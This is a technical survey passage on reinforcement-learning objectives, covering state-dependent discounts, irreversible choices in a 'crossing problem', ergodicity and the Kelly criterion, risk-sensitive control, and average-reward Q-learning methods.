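The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. They imply that a utility function U represents the agent's preferences, and that only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Now fix a state s and an action a, and consider every plan the agent could follow afterwards. By the sixth axiom, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank these plans, and all lotteries over them, in the same way. Two utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in zero point and unit, so

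utility before = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility after.

R acts as a reward and Γ as a discount. Γ must be positive, but the argument doesn't require it to be the same for every state and action.

In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up. The designer values staying on the high path at 50, on the middle path at 0 and on the low path at 100. Starting from the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and jumping one step later is worth 70. Starting from the high path, jumping down twice in a row immediately is worth 70, and doing so one step later is worth 60.

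With a fixed γ, the last four values imply a reward of 70 − 80γ per step on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth 10 more than staying on the high path for any γ, but the designer valued it at 50 less. The preferences satisfy the axioms if Γ can vary, for example with 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

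White's discounts, unlike these, can depend on where an action leads, and this may violate the sixth axiom. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, with a discount of 1 into X and 0.5 into Y. One plan is worth 10 in X and 0 in Y, and another is worth 0 in X and 12 in Y. Before the action, the first plan is better, by 5 to 3. Just after the action, but before it is known whether the agent is in X or Y, the second is better, by 6 to 5. White's intermediate states remove the conflict, because the agent then arrives in a state that has its own discount. The conflict can't arise in the crossing problem, because every action there has only one possible outcome.

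### Discounts above 1

Γ can be greater than 1, which means that the agent cares more about differences in what follows than it would if it were already there. The seventh axiom allows this only if discounting prevails in the long run. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time. With a reward of 25 and Γ = 1.2, the value U of trying to stay satisfies

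U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

so U is 182.5. The value is finite because the chance of slipping outweighs the growth in the weights: 1.2 × ½ is only 0.6.

Meyer and Epstein earlier capped the discount at 1 by assuming that every imaginable sequence of steps has bounded utility. The paper argues that some of these sequences can't happen, just as a chess player can't make the same opening move forever.

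In the crossing problem, the steps of the passage can have a discount of 1 or more, but "stay" and H can't, because the agent can repeat those forever. If each passage step has a discount of 1.01 and everything else has 0.99, a 10-step passage is worth 221 and a 100-step passage is worth 541, while being in H already is worth only 200. A longer delay therefore makes crossing more attractive. The axioms permit this, so they don't guarantee that a discount is sensible.

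In economics, New Keynesian models often let the discount factor temporarily reach or exceed 1 to represent times when nominal interest rates can fall no further, according to *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019).

### What later axioms changed

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) starts from preferences over trajectories. If these preferences are memoryless, each step can add a reward and rescale the utility of what follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the rescaling, so utility is an ordinary sum of rewards.

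In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues dropped the assumption that the environment is Markov. They added a fifth axiom to the four standard ones, which is that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount. If the discount is 1, an agent facing a coin toss between two histories doesn't mind which of them the extra step delays. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they can be represented by a reward and a discount between 0 and 1 that both depend only on the latest observation and action.

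Bowling and colleagues compare policies over finite stretches of every length, so their approach covers discounted, episodic and average-reward objectives. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected total reward is at least as high from some length onwards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. With every discount set to 1, this rule ranks crossing above staying, and crossing now above crossing later.

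Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found a limit to what state-and-action discounts can represent. Suppose an agent values play at 0.5 per step and work at 0.3 per step, and discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 per step and future work by a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.2, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.

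Pitis proves that no single reward and discount defined on the original states can consistently combine objectives like these. The solution is for the agent to remember a weight for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount at every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.7 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent works as planned. An agent that serves two people with different time preferences needs the same kind of memory.

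Two other papers change different axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity, the fourth axiom in the list above. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and a matrix replaces the discount. A designer could then put "do not enter H" first and ordinary reward second, and no reward in H would lead the agent to enter it. But the agent would also give up any amount of ordinary reward to reduce its chance of entering H even slightly.

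*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps a discount that depends on state and action but derives policies that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher values. Such a policy gives every available action a nonzero probability, so in the crossing problem a lower discount on H would delay crossing but not prevent it.

### Marking H in the crossing problem

With γ = 0.99 and n = 10, staying is worth 100. H is worth 200 to an agent already there, so crossing is worth 180.9 after ten steps of discounting, and the agent crosses. There are two ways to mark H so that the agent stays instead.

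The first option is to give H its own discount. With a discount of 0.98, staying in H is worth 2/0.02 = 100 and crossing is worth 90.4, so the agent stays. The break-even discount for H is about 0.982.

The second is to multiply the discount by an extra factor only on the transition into H. Crossing is then worth 180.9 times this factor, and the agent stays if the factor is below about 0.553. A factor of 0.5 gives crossing the same value as a discount of 0.98 in H.

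Varying the discount also breaks a link with average reward. White points out that when γ is constant, a policy's discounted value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, equals its gain divided by 1 − γ. Policies therefore rank as they do under average reward. But with a discount of 0.98 in H, staying and crossing both score 100 on this measure, although their gains are 1 and 2.

### A changed discount is a value judgement

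A designer could get the same behaviour by changing the rewards. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* proves that for any preferences that satisfy its axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function preserves the optimal value of every state. That reward is the utility of an action minus γ times the expected utility of the next state, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. With a discount of 0.98 and a reward of 2 per step, H has a utility of 100, so the equivalent reward at γ = 0.99 is 100 − 99 = 1 per step. Lowering H's discount from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore has the same effect on its value as keeping the discount at 0.99 and cutting the reward from 2 to 1.

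At the original γ, the extra factor of 0.5 is equivalent to a fee of 99 on entering H. They are no longer equivalent if the operators later raise γ to 0.999. Staying is then worth 1,000. Crossing is worth about 1,882 with the fee, so the agent crosses, but only 990 with the factor, so the agent stays. An advantage of discounting the entry is that a factor of 0.5 keeps the agent in W for every γ below 1, whereas any fixed fee fails to do so once γ is close enough to 1.

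The equivalence with rewards holds only for the best policy. In the cliff example, the fixed-γ version still reverses the ranking of staying on the high path and staying on the middle path. An agent that never finds the best policy may therefore choose a worse policy over a better one.

Like a constant γ, a changed discount can represent a chance that the run ends. A discount of 0.98 in H corresponds to a 2% risk at each step, compared with 1% elsewhere, and a factor of 0.5 at the entrance corresponds to a 50% risk on entry. White shows that if a discount is random, only its average for each transition matters, so the agent values the 50% risk and the factor of 0.5 identically. If the risk isn't real, the designer has decided that H's rewards should count for less, and needs a reason for this.

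### Where marks fail

The designer has to know in advance which states to mark. If the agent can reach a second, unmarked permanent state that also gives a reward of 2 per step, going there has a discounted return of 164 even if it takes 20 steps, so the agent ignores H and gets stuck there.

The agent's choice depends on the state's reward and exact discount as well as its position. If H's reward is 3 instead of 2, crossing is worth 136 even with H's discount at 0.98, and the agent crosses. With the original reward of 2, the agent stays when H's discount is 0.981 and crosses when it is 0.983.

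A discount factor of 0 on the transition into H makes the agent ignore any reward in H, however large. But it doesn't discount the reward for the entering step, so the agent still enters H if that step gives a one-off bonus of more than about 109.5.

More seriously, a low discount factor can attract the agent to the state it was meant to discourage. It deters entry only if what follows has positive value. If the agent expects losses, the low factor reduces their weight and gives the agent a reason to enter.

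Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step in W, so staying there forever is worth −100 when γ = 0.99. The agent can also move in one step to a permanent state where the reward is −40 per step and the designer has set the discount to 0.5. That state has value −40/(1 − 0.5) = −80, so entering it is worth −1 + 0.99 × (−80) = −80.2. Since this is better than −100, the agent enters and then receives −40 at every step instead of −1.

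White's taxi did something similar when the discount depended only on the state. To end the task at the pickup, the designer set the discount to 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. After picking up the passenger, the taxi repeatedly drove one square away and came back. Coming back cut off all later negative rewards and gave a total of −2.6, which was better than the total for the whole journey, so the taxi never delivered the passenger. Putting the discount on the pickup action prevented this, because the taxi couldn't pick up the same passenger again.

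When discounts vary, subtracting a constant from every reward can also change the agent's decisions. With a single γ, it lowers all values in an endless task equally and changes no decision. Suppose we subtract 3 from every reward in the crossing problem with H's discount at 0.98, so that the rewards are −2 in W, −3 in the passage and −1 in H. Staying is now worth −200 and crossing −73.9, so the agent crosses. If H had the same discount as the other states, crossing would be worth −119.1, so the lower discount makes H *more* attractive. Even subtracting 0.25 changes the decision, since staying is then worth 75 and crossing 76.7.

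### Learning the discounts

A program could learn the discounts instead of having a person choose each one. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to set a discount for each state. They treat the discount mainly as an aid to learning. A high discount lets the agent take distant rewards into account, but it also gives more weight to estimates of future value, which are more unreliable in some states than in others.

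A learning agent usually adjusts its value estimates to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for a state and a target, which is the reward plus the discount times its estimate for the next state. Training the discount network to reduce the same difference fails because the network's output is part of the target. The network can reduce the difference by lowering the discount, which makes the target depend less on the noisy estimate of the next state.

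Wang and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a simulated navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1, using the standard learning algorithm SAC. The discount could range from 0.9 to 0.999. When trained in the obvious way, it collapsed to about 0.911 in almost every state, with a standard deviation across states of 0.0014. That training included penalties that kept the discount away from its limits. Without them, it fell to exactly 0.9 in every state.

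The fix is to compare the one-step target with a separate estimate that sums rewards over several steps, using a reference discount the network can't directly change. For example, if the reward is 1, the next state's estimated value is 50 and the longer estimate is 46, the best-fitting discount is 45/50 = 0.9, and a lower one would make the fit worse. With this objective, the average discount was 0.971 and the standard deviation was 0.0216, about 15 times as large as before. The average return rose only from 26.35 to 27.17, so the collapse had not prevented the agent from learning the task.

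In the simplest case, where the value estimates are exact for a constant reference discount, the best-fitting learned discount would be that same constant in every state. Differences between states therefore come largely from errors and mismatches in the estimates, and the learned discounts don't show how much each state's future *should* count.

Wang and colleagues prove convergence for a much simpler setting than the one they tested. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, exact policy evaluation, and fixed discounts that are all below some limit less than 1. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or discounts that change while the agent learns.

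AdaGamma was tested with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, on the navigation task and on two simulated walking robots, Humanoid and Ant. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Best fixed γ tried | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | SAC | 27.82 | 27.96 | 28.25 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | PPO | 22.58 | 25.71 | 26.31 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 5,371 | 6,346 | 6,908 |
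| Humanoid | PPO | 412 | 456 | 477 |
| Ant | SAC | 3,101 | 3,779 | 4,130 |
| Ant | PPO | 990 | 1,065 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma had the highest average in every row. With SAC, however, a better fixed discount would have given nearly two thirds of the improvement on Humanoid and Ant. Some differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. For example, AdaGamma's standard deviation on Ant with SAC was 1,155. On the navigation task, the average safety cost with SAC fell from 52.5 to 29.4, but the standard deviations were 40.8 and 18.6. On Acrobot, a simpler task, PPO did worse with AdaGamma.

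Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to variation between states, because fixed discounts at or near the learned average did worse. That explanation doesn't fit all of the results. On the navigation task, the learned discount averaged 0.9989 with SAC, and the upper limit was 0.999, so nearly every state must have had almost the same discount. With PPO on Ant, the average equalled the limit to four decimal places. In these cases, changes in the discount during training, or chance, are likelier explanations.

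They also ran a four-week trial with about a million users of the delivery company JD Logistics. AdaGamma with SAC chose coupons for half of them, and ordinary SAC chose coupons for the other half. AdaGamma's recommendations led to significantly more orders per user, while coupon subsidies were almost the same share of sales in both groups.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would enter a permanent high-reward state. Its choice could depend on the discount, since an agent refuses a 10-step passage at the lowest discount AdaGamma allows and accepts it at the highest. A network that adjusts discounts to fit noisy value estimates could therefore determine whether the agent makes an irreversible move, even if no one has decided how much the rewards in H should count.

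## When an expected average misleads an agent that lives only once

The discounts described so far weight each reward by when or where the agent receives it. If an action has uncertain results, each criterion also averages over the possible runs, weighted by probability. But an agent that takes an irreversible gamble lives through only one of those runs, and its rewards can be far from the average.

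### The risky crossing

Suppose the ten-step passage from W leads to H only with probability 0.6. Otherwise it leads to a pit, an absorbing state with no reward. The rewards are still 1 per step in W, 0 in the passage and 2 in H.

This *risky crossing* has a gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and staying has a gain of 1, so average-reward and Blackwell-optimal agents cross. An agent that discounts geometrically crosses if 1.2γ¹⁰ > 1, or γ is above about 0.982. At γ = 0.99, crossing is worth 108.5 and staying is worth 100.

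About 600 in every 1,000 agents that cross earn 2 per step forever, and the other 400 earn nothing, so none has a long-run average of 1.2. The gain equation doesn't rule out crossing, because it compares only expected gains, and the expected gain is still 1.2 when the agent sets out.

Changing how the agent weights rewards over time doesn't address this. If the agent gets its usual reward of 1 at every step of the passage, crossing is better for every γ above 0, because the expected reward at each step after the passage is 1.2 instead of 1. If the passage gives no reward, an impatient agent stays in W, but only because of the wait. With γ = 0.9, it refuses the gamble when the passage takes ten steps but accepts the same gamble when the passage takes one.

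A transition-dependent discount can make the agent more selective. With γ = 0.99 and an extra factor of 0.7 on entering H, a certain crossing is worth 126.6 and the risky one 76, so the agent accepts only the certain one. But the extra discount only makes H less valuable. The agent still multiplies that value by the probability of reaching H, so it accepts a risky crossing once the chance of success is above about 79%.

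A series of such gambles can make ruin almost certain. Suppose another risky passage leads from H to a state with a reward of 4 per step, and so on through ten passages, with the reward doubling each time until it reaches 1,024. Each passage multiplies the expected long-run reward by 1.2, so an agent that maximizes gain takes all ten, for a gain of about 6.2. Only 0.6% of such agents reach the last state, and the rest end up in the pit.

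### When one run matches the average

Baumann and colleagues distinguish two versions of reward ergodicity. The strict version requires that, with probability 1, the average reward across infinitely many runs at every step equals the long-run average along a single run. Even a guaranteed crossing fails this test, because every run has a reward of 0 during the passage and a long-run average of 2. The weaker version, *asymptotic* ergodicity, requires only that the average across runs approach the single-run average as the number of steps grows.

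A policy's rewards are provably asymptotically ergodic if the policy leads to a single closed region of states and is not periodic, meaning that it does not visit states in a rigid cycle. This result applies to a finite process with fixed transition probabilities and rewards that depend only on the transition. For strict ergodicity, every state must also stay reachable from every other, and the starting state must be drawn from the policy's long-run distribution.

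Breaking the rule about cycles does little harm. If the robot in the three rooms gets its whole reward of 3 on the move from C to A, the average reward across runs that start together is 3 on every third step and 0 on the others, though each run averages 1 per step over time. A small chance of pausing in any room removes the problem. Breaking the rule about closed regions is more serious. The risky crossing can end in H or the pit, and the agent's long-run average depends on which one it reaches.

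Baumann and colleagues describe several other ways in which ergodicity breaks:

- A reward may depend on earlier rewards, as it does when a player bets a share of a growing or shrinking fortune. Adding the fortune to the state doesn't restore ergodicity, because its distribution keeps spreading out.
- Transition probabilities may change over time, or appear to change because other agents are learning too.
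- A delivery robot may work in either a small town or a big city, with different risks in each. The policy with the best average over both places may be wrong in each of them.

They also list absorbing states, such as the destruction of the delivery robot, but an absorbing state does not always break the asymptotic version. If the robot always takes the direct route, destruction is the only closed region, so both averages end at 0. Average reward handles this case correctly because a small risk repeated forever becomes a certainty, which is not true of a gamble the agent takes only once.

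Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, had given a different example of non-ergodic rewards, a process whose reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step. The example is mistaken because, by the law of large numbers, the average reward per step tends to 0 with probability 1, even though the total fluctuates without bound.

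### The coin-toss game

Multiplicative rewards cause a different problem. In the betting game from the first section, a fair coin toss either raises the player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Baumann and colleagues adapted the game from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which treats risk aversion as the best response to how wealth grows.

A player who starts with 100 has 150 or 60 after one round, an average of 105. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. They average 110.25, but only one leaves the player ahead. A win and a loss together multiply the fortune by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5.1% a round.

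After 1,000 rounds, the expected fortune is about 1.5 × 10²³, but the typical fortune is about 10⁻²¹. About one player in 7,000 has more than they started with. Nearly all of the expected fortune comes from runs with around 714 heads, and the chance of getting that many is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

If the player stakes a fraction F of the fortune each round, the expected fortune grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round. A geometric agent that can choose F, and whose reward is the change in its fortune, therefore stakes everything, whatever its γ, because a larger stake raises the expected reward both now and later.

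Average reward doesn't solve this, because it takes the expectation across runs before averaging over time, and the expected fortune grows by 5% every round. Averaging over time first doesn't solve it either. A player who stakes everything loses at most the original 100, which over endless rounds comes to an average of 0 per round, the same as for a player who never bets. To tell the two players apart, the criterion has to measure the *rate of growth* instead of the reward per step.

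### Transforming the total

An *ergodicity transformation* is a function of the running total whose step-to-step changes have the same average across many runs as over time in one long run. An agent that uses an ordinary learning algorithm to maximize the expected change in this function also maximizes its own long-run growth. According to *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), the function is linear when gains and losses are added to the total and logarithmic when they multiply it.

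In the coin-toss game, a win raises the logarithm of the fortune by 0.405 and a loss lowers it by 0.511, whatever the fortune is. The average change is −0.053 per round, which corresponds to the typical loss of 5.1%. With a stake of F, the average change is

½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

Expected log wealth is highest at a stake of F = 0.25, where the typical fortune grows by about 0.6% a round. At any stake above 0.5, the typical fortune shrinks. The rule of maximizing expected log wealth is called the *Kelly criterion*, after a 1956 paper on gambling and information.

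An agent in an unfamiliar environment must learn the transformation from data. The method in the 2023 paper records one run and estimates how the typical size of the next change depends on the current total. It then stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large. In the coin-toss game, the typical change is proportional to the total, u, so the method integrates a function proportional to 1/u, which gives the logarithm.

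To test this, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained the standard algorithm PPO with three kinds of reward, then ran each learned policy 100 times. Each run started from 100 and lasted 1,000 rounds.

| Reward during training | Median final fortune | Mean final fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fortune | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log fortune | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

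The medians are good evidence that the transformation helps a typical player. Staking 25% throughout would give a median of about 50,000, so the agents probably hadn't found the best policy. The means are much less informative, because they depend on rare runs. When the researchers ran the first policy a million times, its mean rose from 115 to about 48,000.

They also combined the learned transformation with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, and tested it over five runs on two simulated machines whose dimensions they changed after training. The transformation slightly improved performance on balancing a pole. When a robot arm had to reach a point, only the transformed version still worked after one link was lengthened. These tests measured robustness to such changes, and neither involved a permanent choice between a better and a worse state. The method also needs a complete record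 of rewards before each update, and its transformation does not depend on the agent's state or action.

No such transformation exists for the risky crossing. The total never changes in the pit, so any function of it stays constant there. For one run to match the average, the function would also have to stay constant in H, and then it could not distinguish H from the pit.

### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

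Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their objective is

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × estimated growth rate,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. For multiplicative rewards, the growth rate of a single run is a geometric mean. To handle other rewards, including negative ones, they add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the absolute value and restore the sign.

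In a simulated moon landing, the method did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning at every nonzero λ tested. On the pole-balancing task, it did better at most values of λ. In the coin-toss game, with λ = 1, it learned a winning strategy.

Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that every state stays reachable, so it doesn't cover permanent choices, but we can still apply their estimate to the risky crossing. With N = 5, a window's score is the fifth root of 10 (about 1.58) in H, the fifth root of 5 (about 1.38) in W, and 0 in the pit. If λ = 1 and we ignore the cost of the passage, an agent that maximizes the expected score crosses only if its chance of success is above 87%. With N = 2, the threshold is 71%. The window length therefore also determines how cautious the agent is, although Sheng and Baumann chose it to capture how rewards develop over time.

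### Training over repeated rounds

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) leave the reward unchanged and make the agent repeat its decision many times within each training episode.

In one experiment, a safe action multiplied wealth by 1.2, while a risky action halved it with probability p and otherwise doubled it. An agent maximizing expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p exceeds 0.53, and one maximizing the growth rate should switch at about 0.37. Agents that made one decision per episode switched close to 0.53. With repeated rounds, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

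In another experiment, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to invest in a bet that multiplied the stake by 3 or by 0.2. When the chance of winning is even, an agent that maximizes expected wealth invests everything, but the Kelly criterion gives a fraction of 37.5%. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents at each setting of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds per episode, and found that more rounds brought the policies closer to the Kelly fraction. Training a single agent to handle every probability of winning was harder to stabilize and took longer.

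Verbruggen and colleagues' method works because typical results dominate what the agent experiences. This is slightly worrying, because the agent's reward is still the change in its wealth, so the policy with the highest expected reward is still to invest everything. Over 20 rounds at even odds, that policy multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, but more than 85% of this expectation comes from runs with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000 runs. An agent that sampled enough runs, or worked out the odds from a model, would go back to investing everything. Repetition doesn't help with the risky crossing, because a longer episode leaves the chance of reaching H at 60%.

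### Blackwell optimality for a cautious agent

*Risk-sensitive* control builds caution into the criterion. It replaces the expected total reward with the *entropic utility*

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × total reward)],

where a negative θ makes the agent averse to risk and a θ close to 0 gives almost the ordinary expectation. With γ = 0.99 and θ = −0.01, the risky crossing is worth 69.7, so the agent stays in W for 100. It still accepts a certain crossing, worth 180.9.

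*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains why Blackwell's theorem doesn't carry over directly to risk-sensitive control. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, so the agent's effective risk aversion shrinks by a factor of γ at every step. The best discounted policy may therefore change over time, but Blackwell's proof compares a finite number of fixed policies.

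One example uses costs instead of rewards. At every second step, the agent can pay nothing and face a 50% chance of a cost of 8, or pay 1 to reduce that chance to about 10%. Paying lowers the expected cost from 4 to 1.8, but a very risk-averse agent refuses because paying also raises the worst possible cost from 8 to 9. With γ = 0.99 and θ = 5, which means strong risk aversion when the totals are costs, the agent refuses for roughly 113 steps and pays from then on. With γ = 0.999, it refuses for about 1,130 steps.

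Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner proved a modified theorem in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024). When γ is close enough to 1, always following the rule that the best discounted policy uses at a given step, such as the tenth, is optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average. How close γ must be can depend on the step.

For simplicity, Pitera and Stettner assume that every action can lead to every state in one step. They note that weaker conditions on mixing and communication are enough, but an absorbing state such as H or the pit violates their stated assumption.

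The long-run average version behaves strangely when a gamble is permanent. For any negative θ, the risky crossing has value 0, the reward per step in the pit, even if the chance of falling in is one in a trillion. This is because the entropic utility of the total reward stops growing. With θ = −0.01 and a one-in-a-trillion risk, it never exceeds about 2,763, and an agent that stays in W has earned more than that after 2,764 steps. A discounted agent with γ = 0.99 accepts this risk, but one with γ above about 0.9997 refuses it. For any positive θ, the long-run average version depends only on the best case, so the agent crosses if there is any chance of reaching H.

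The coin-toss game shows that the shape of the function also matters. When Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained PPO with a risk-averse exponential transformation, it consistently learned not to bet. This avoids ruin but gives up the growth available from a 25% stake.

### The reply from expected-utility theory

Many economists deny that this reveals a flaw in taking expectations. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility applies to a single choice that one person makes once. It weights the utility of each possible result by its probability, and nobody has to receive the average. So it is not in itself an objection to expected utility that no run of the risky crossing earns 1.2.

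Whether the agent should cross depends on its utility function. If the function is *concave*, each further unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is averse to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of a run's long-run average reward. The risky crossing then has an expected utility of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85, and staying has a utility of 1, so the agent stays. It would cross only if its chance of success were above about 71%. If utility is instead the logarithm of that average, the pit has a utility of minus infinity, and the agent accepts no risk of it.

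Concave utility also explains cautious betting in the coin-toss game. The table shows the best stake under four utility functions and how often a player who keeps to that stake is ahead after 1,000 rounds.

| Utility of wealth x | Best stake | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 0.01% |
| √x | 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 49% |
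| ln x | 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | 96% |
| −1/x | 12.5% | 0.62% | 0.47% | 99.6% |

Maximizing the growth rate gives the same answer as logarithmic utility, and Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows this for a standard investment problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth-optimal share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². In expected-utility theory, the optimal share is this amount divided by the investor's risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If r is 3%, μ is 8% and σ is 20%, the growth-optimal investor borrows to hold 125% of their wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with a risk aversion of 5 holds 25%.

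Supporters of maximizing the growth rate can answer that their strategy almost certainly ends up ahead of any other fixed stake over a long enough run. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, agreed, but denied that this makes the strategy best. The player with square-root utility should stake 50% whether the game lasts one round or a million. A 25% stake is almost sure to win in the long run, but the rare large fortunes from staking 50% are big enough to give that stake the higher expected utility.

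Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which choosing the process with the higher average growth rate leads to ruin. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides wealth by 1,000, so the person ends with a fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^−200,000. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, but A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare disaster lowers B's average to about −19 powers of ten per round, compared with −3 for A. The example is a good argument against using growth rates for short lives. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the disaster would almost certainly happen and B would be worse.

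### What remains in dispute

Researchers disagree about where an agent's caution should come from. In the growth-rate approach, the way rewards accumulate determines the transformation, whereas expected-utility theory treats it as a preference, on which two agents in the same environment may reasonably differ. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that a general theory of risky decisions can't leave out psychology, and that critics of utility theory have misunderstood it. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that the two theories make different predictions and that laboratory experiments favour the growth-rate approach. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism remained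 unanswered.

The experimental evidence is also contested. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) sets out axioms for agents that maximize growth, and starts from a 2021 experiment by Meder and colleagues in which people's apparent utility functions changed when gains and losses multiplied instead of adding up. Doctor and colleagues object that participants made 312 choices but only ten, drawn at random, affected their pay, and that the experimenters kept final payments between $0 and about $560. The multiplicative version was also harder to judge, which could by itself have made people more cautious.

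The designer of an artificial agent can leave the question about human behaviour open, but must decide what the reward numbers mean. If they are utilities in the sense of the expected-utility axioms, a reward of 2 per step for ever is by definition worth a gamble at any odds better than even, so crossing at 60% is correct even for an agent that lives only once. If they are deliveries, points or money, the numbers don't determine how much risk of permanent failure is acceptable. An agent that maximizes their expected value is then neutral towards that risk, even if nobody chose this.

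## Learning each objective when mistakes cannot be undone

In every calculation so far, the agent knew the transition probabilities and the rewards. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn them by acting. In the crossing problem, it can only learn the reward in H by going there, and once there it can never leave.

Suppose H is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or 0.5 per step. The expected reward is 1.25, so an average-reward agent crosses, and half the time it ends up with 0.5 per step instead of the 1 it had in W. It learns this too late to go back, but other agents can use what it learned. If 1,000 agents face the same H and all cross, their expected total reward is 1,250 per step in the long run. If one crosses first and the rest follow only if it reports a reward of 2, the expected total is about 1,500.

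### What a single run can teach

*Q-learning*, a standard method for discounted problems, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The estimates provably converge if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

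A single run of the crossing problem can't meet that condition. Many learning agents explore by acting at random on, say, 1% of steps. Half of the random actions in W are "cross", so an agent that prefers to stay leaves anyway after about 200 steps and never observes W again. Yu and Heidt therefore allow the data to come from a simulator or from several runs or agents.

Learning with transition-dependent discounts generally requires the same coverage, but if the discount on entering H is 0, the agent can value that move without any data from H. Learning with average reward also requires an estimate of the gain and more regular updates.

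Blackwell optimality is the hardest objective to learn because it can depend on exact ties. In the earlier version where entering H gives a bonus of exactly 10, the agent should stay in W. If it estimates the bonus at 10.001, crossing is Blackwell optimal in its model. Even for bias optimality alone, Yu and Heidt point to a method that finds an optimal policy with high probability only in communicating processes that meet strong conditions on the uniqueness of the best policy.

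### Average reward when mistakes can be undone

For weakly communicating processes there is a simple method, *relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning*, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 2001. It repeats three steps:

1. Take action a in state s, and observe the reward R and the next state s′.
2. Compute the error R − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Here f(Q) is the current estimate of the gain, for example the largest entry in the table of estimates.
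3. Change Q(s, a) by a small multiple of the error.

Without f(Q), the estimates would keep growing because no discount limits them. Subtracting f(Q) makes the table self-correcting. If all the entries are too high, f(Q) is too high as well, so the next updates lower them.

The robot in the three rooms earns a reward of 1 for each move and 0 for staying put. All estimates start at 0, the step size is ½, and the robot updates every state-action pair at once. The estimate for moving becomes 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1, while the estimate for staying remains 0. The largest estimate also serves as the gain estimate, which therefore approaches the true gain of 1. If the robot instead earns 3 for moving from C to A and 0 for everything else, the estimates for moving from A, B and C settle at −1, 0 and 1. The differences between these values equal the differences in bias between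 the rooms.

Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced *Differential Q-learning* in 2021. It stores the gain estimate as a separate number and corrects it with a multiple of the same error that updates the table. The estimate always equals a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the table's entries, so the method is a special case of RVI Q-learning.

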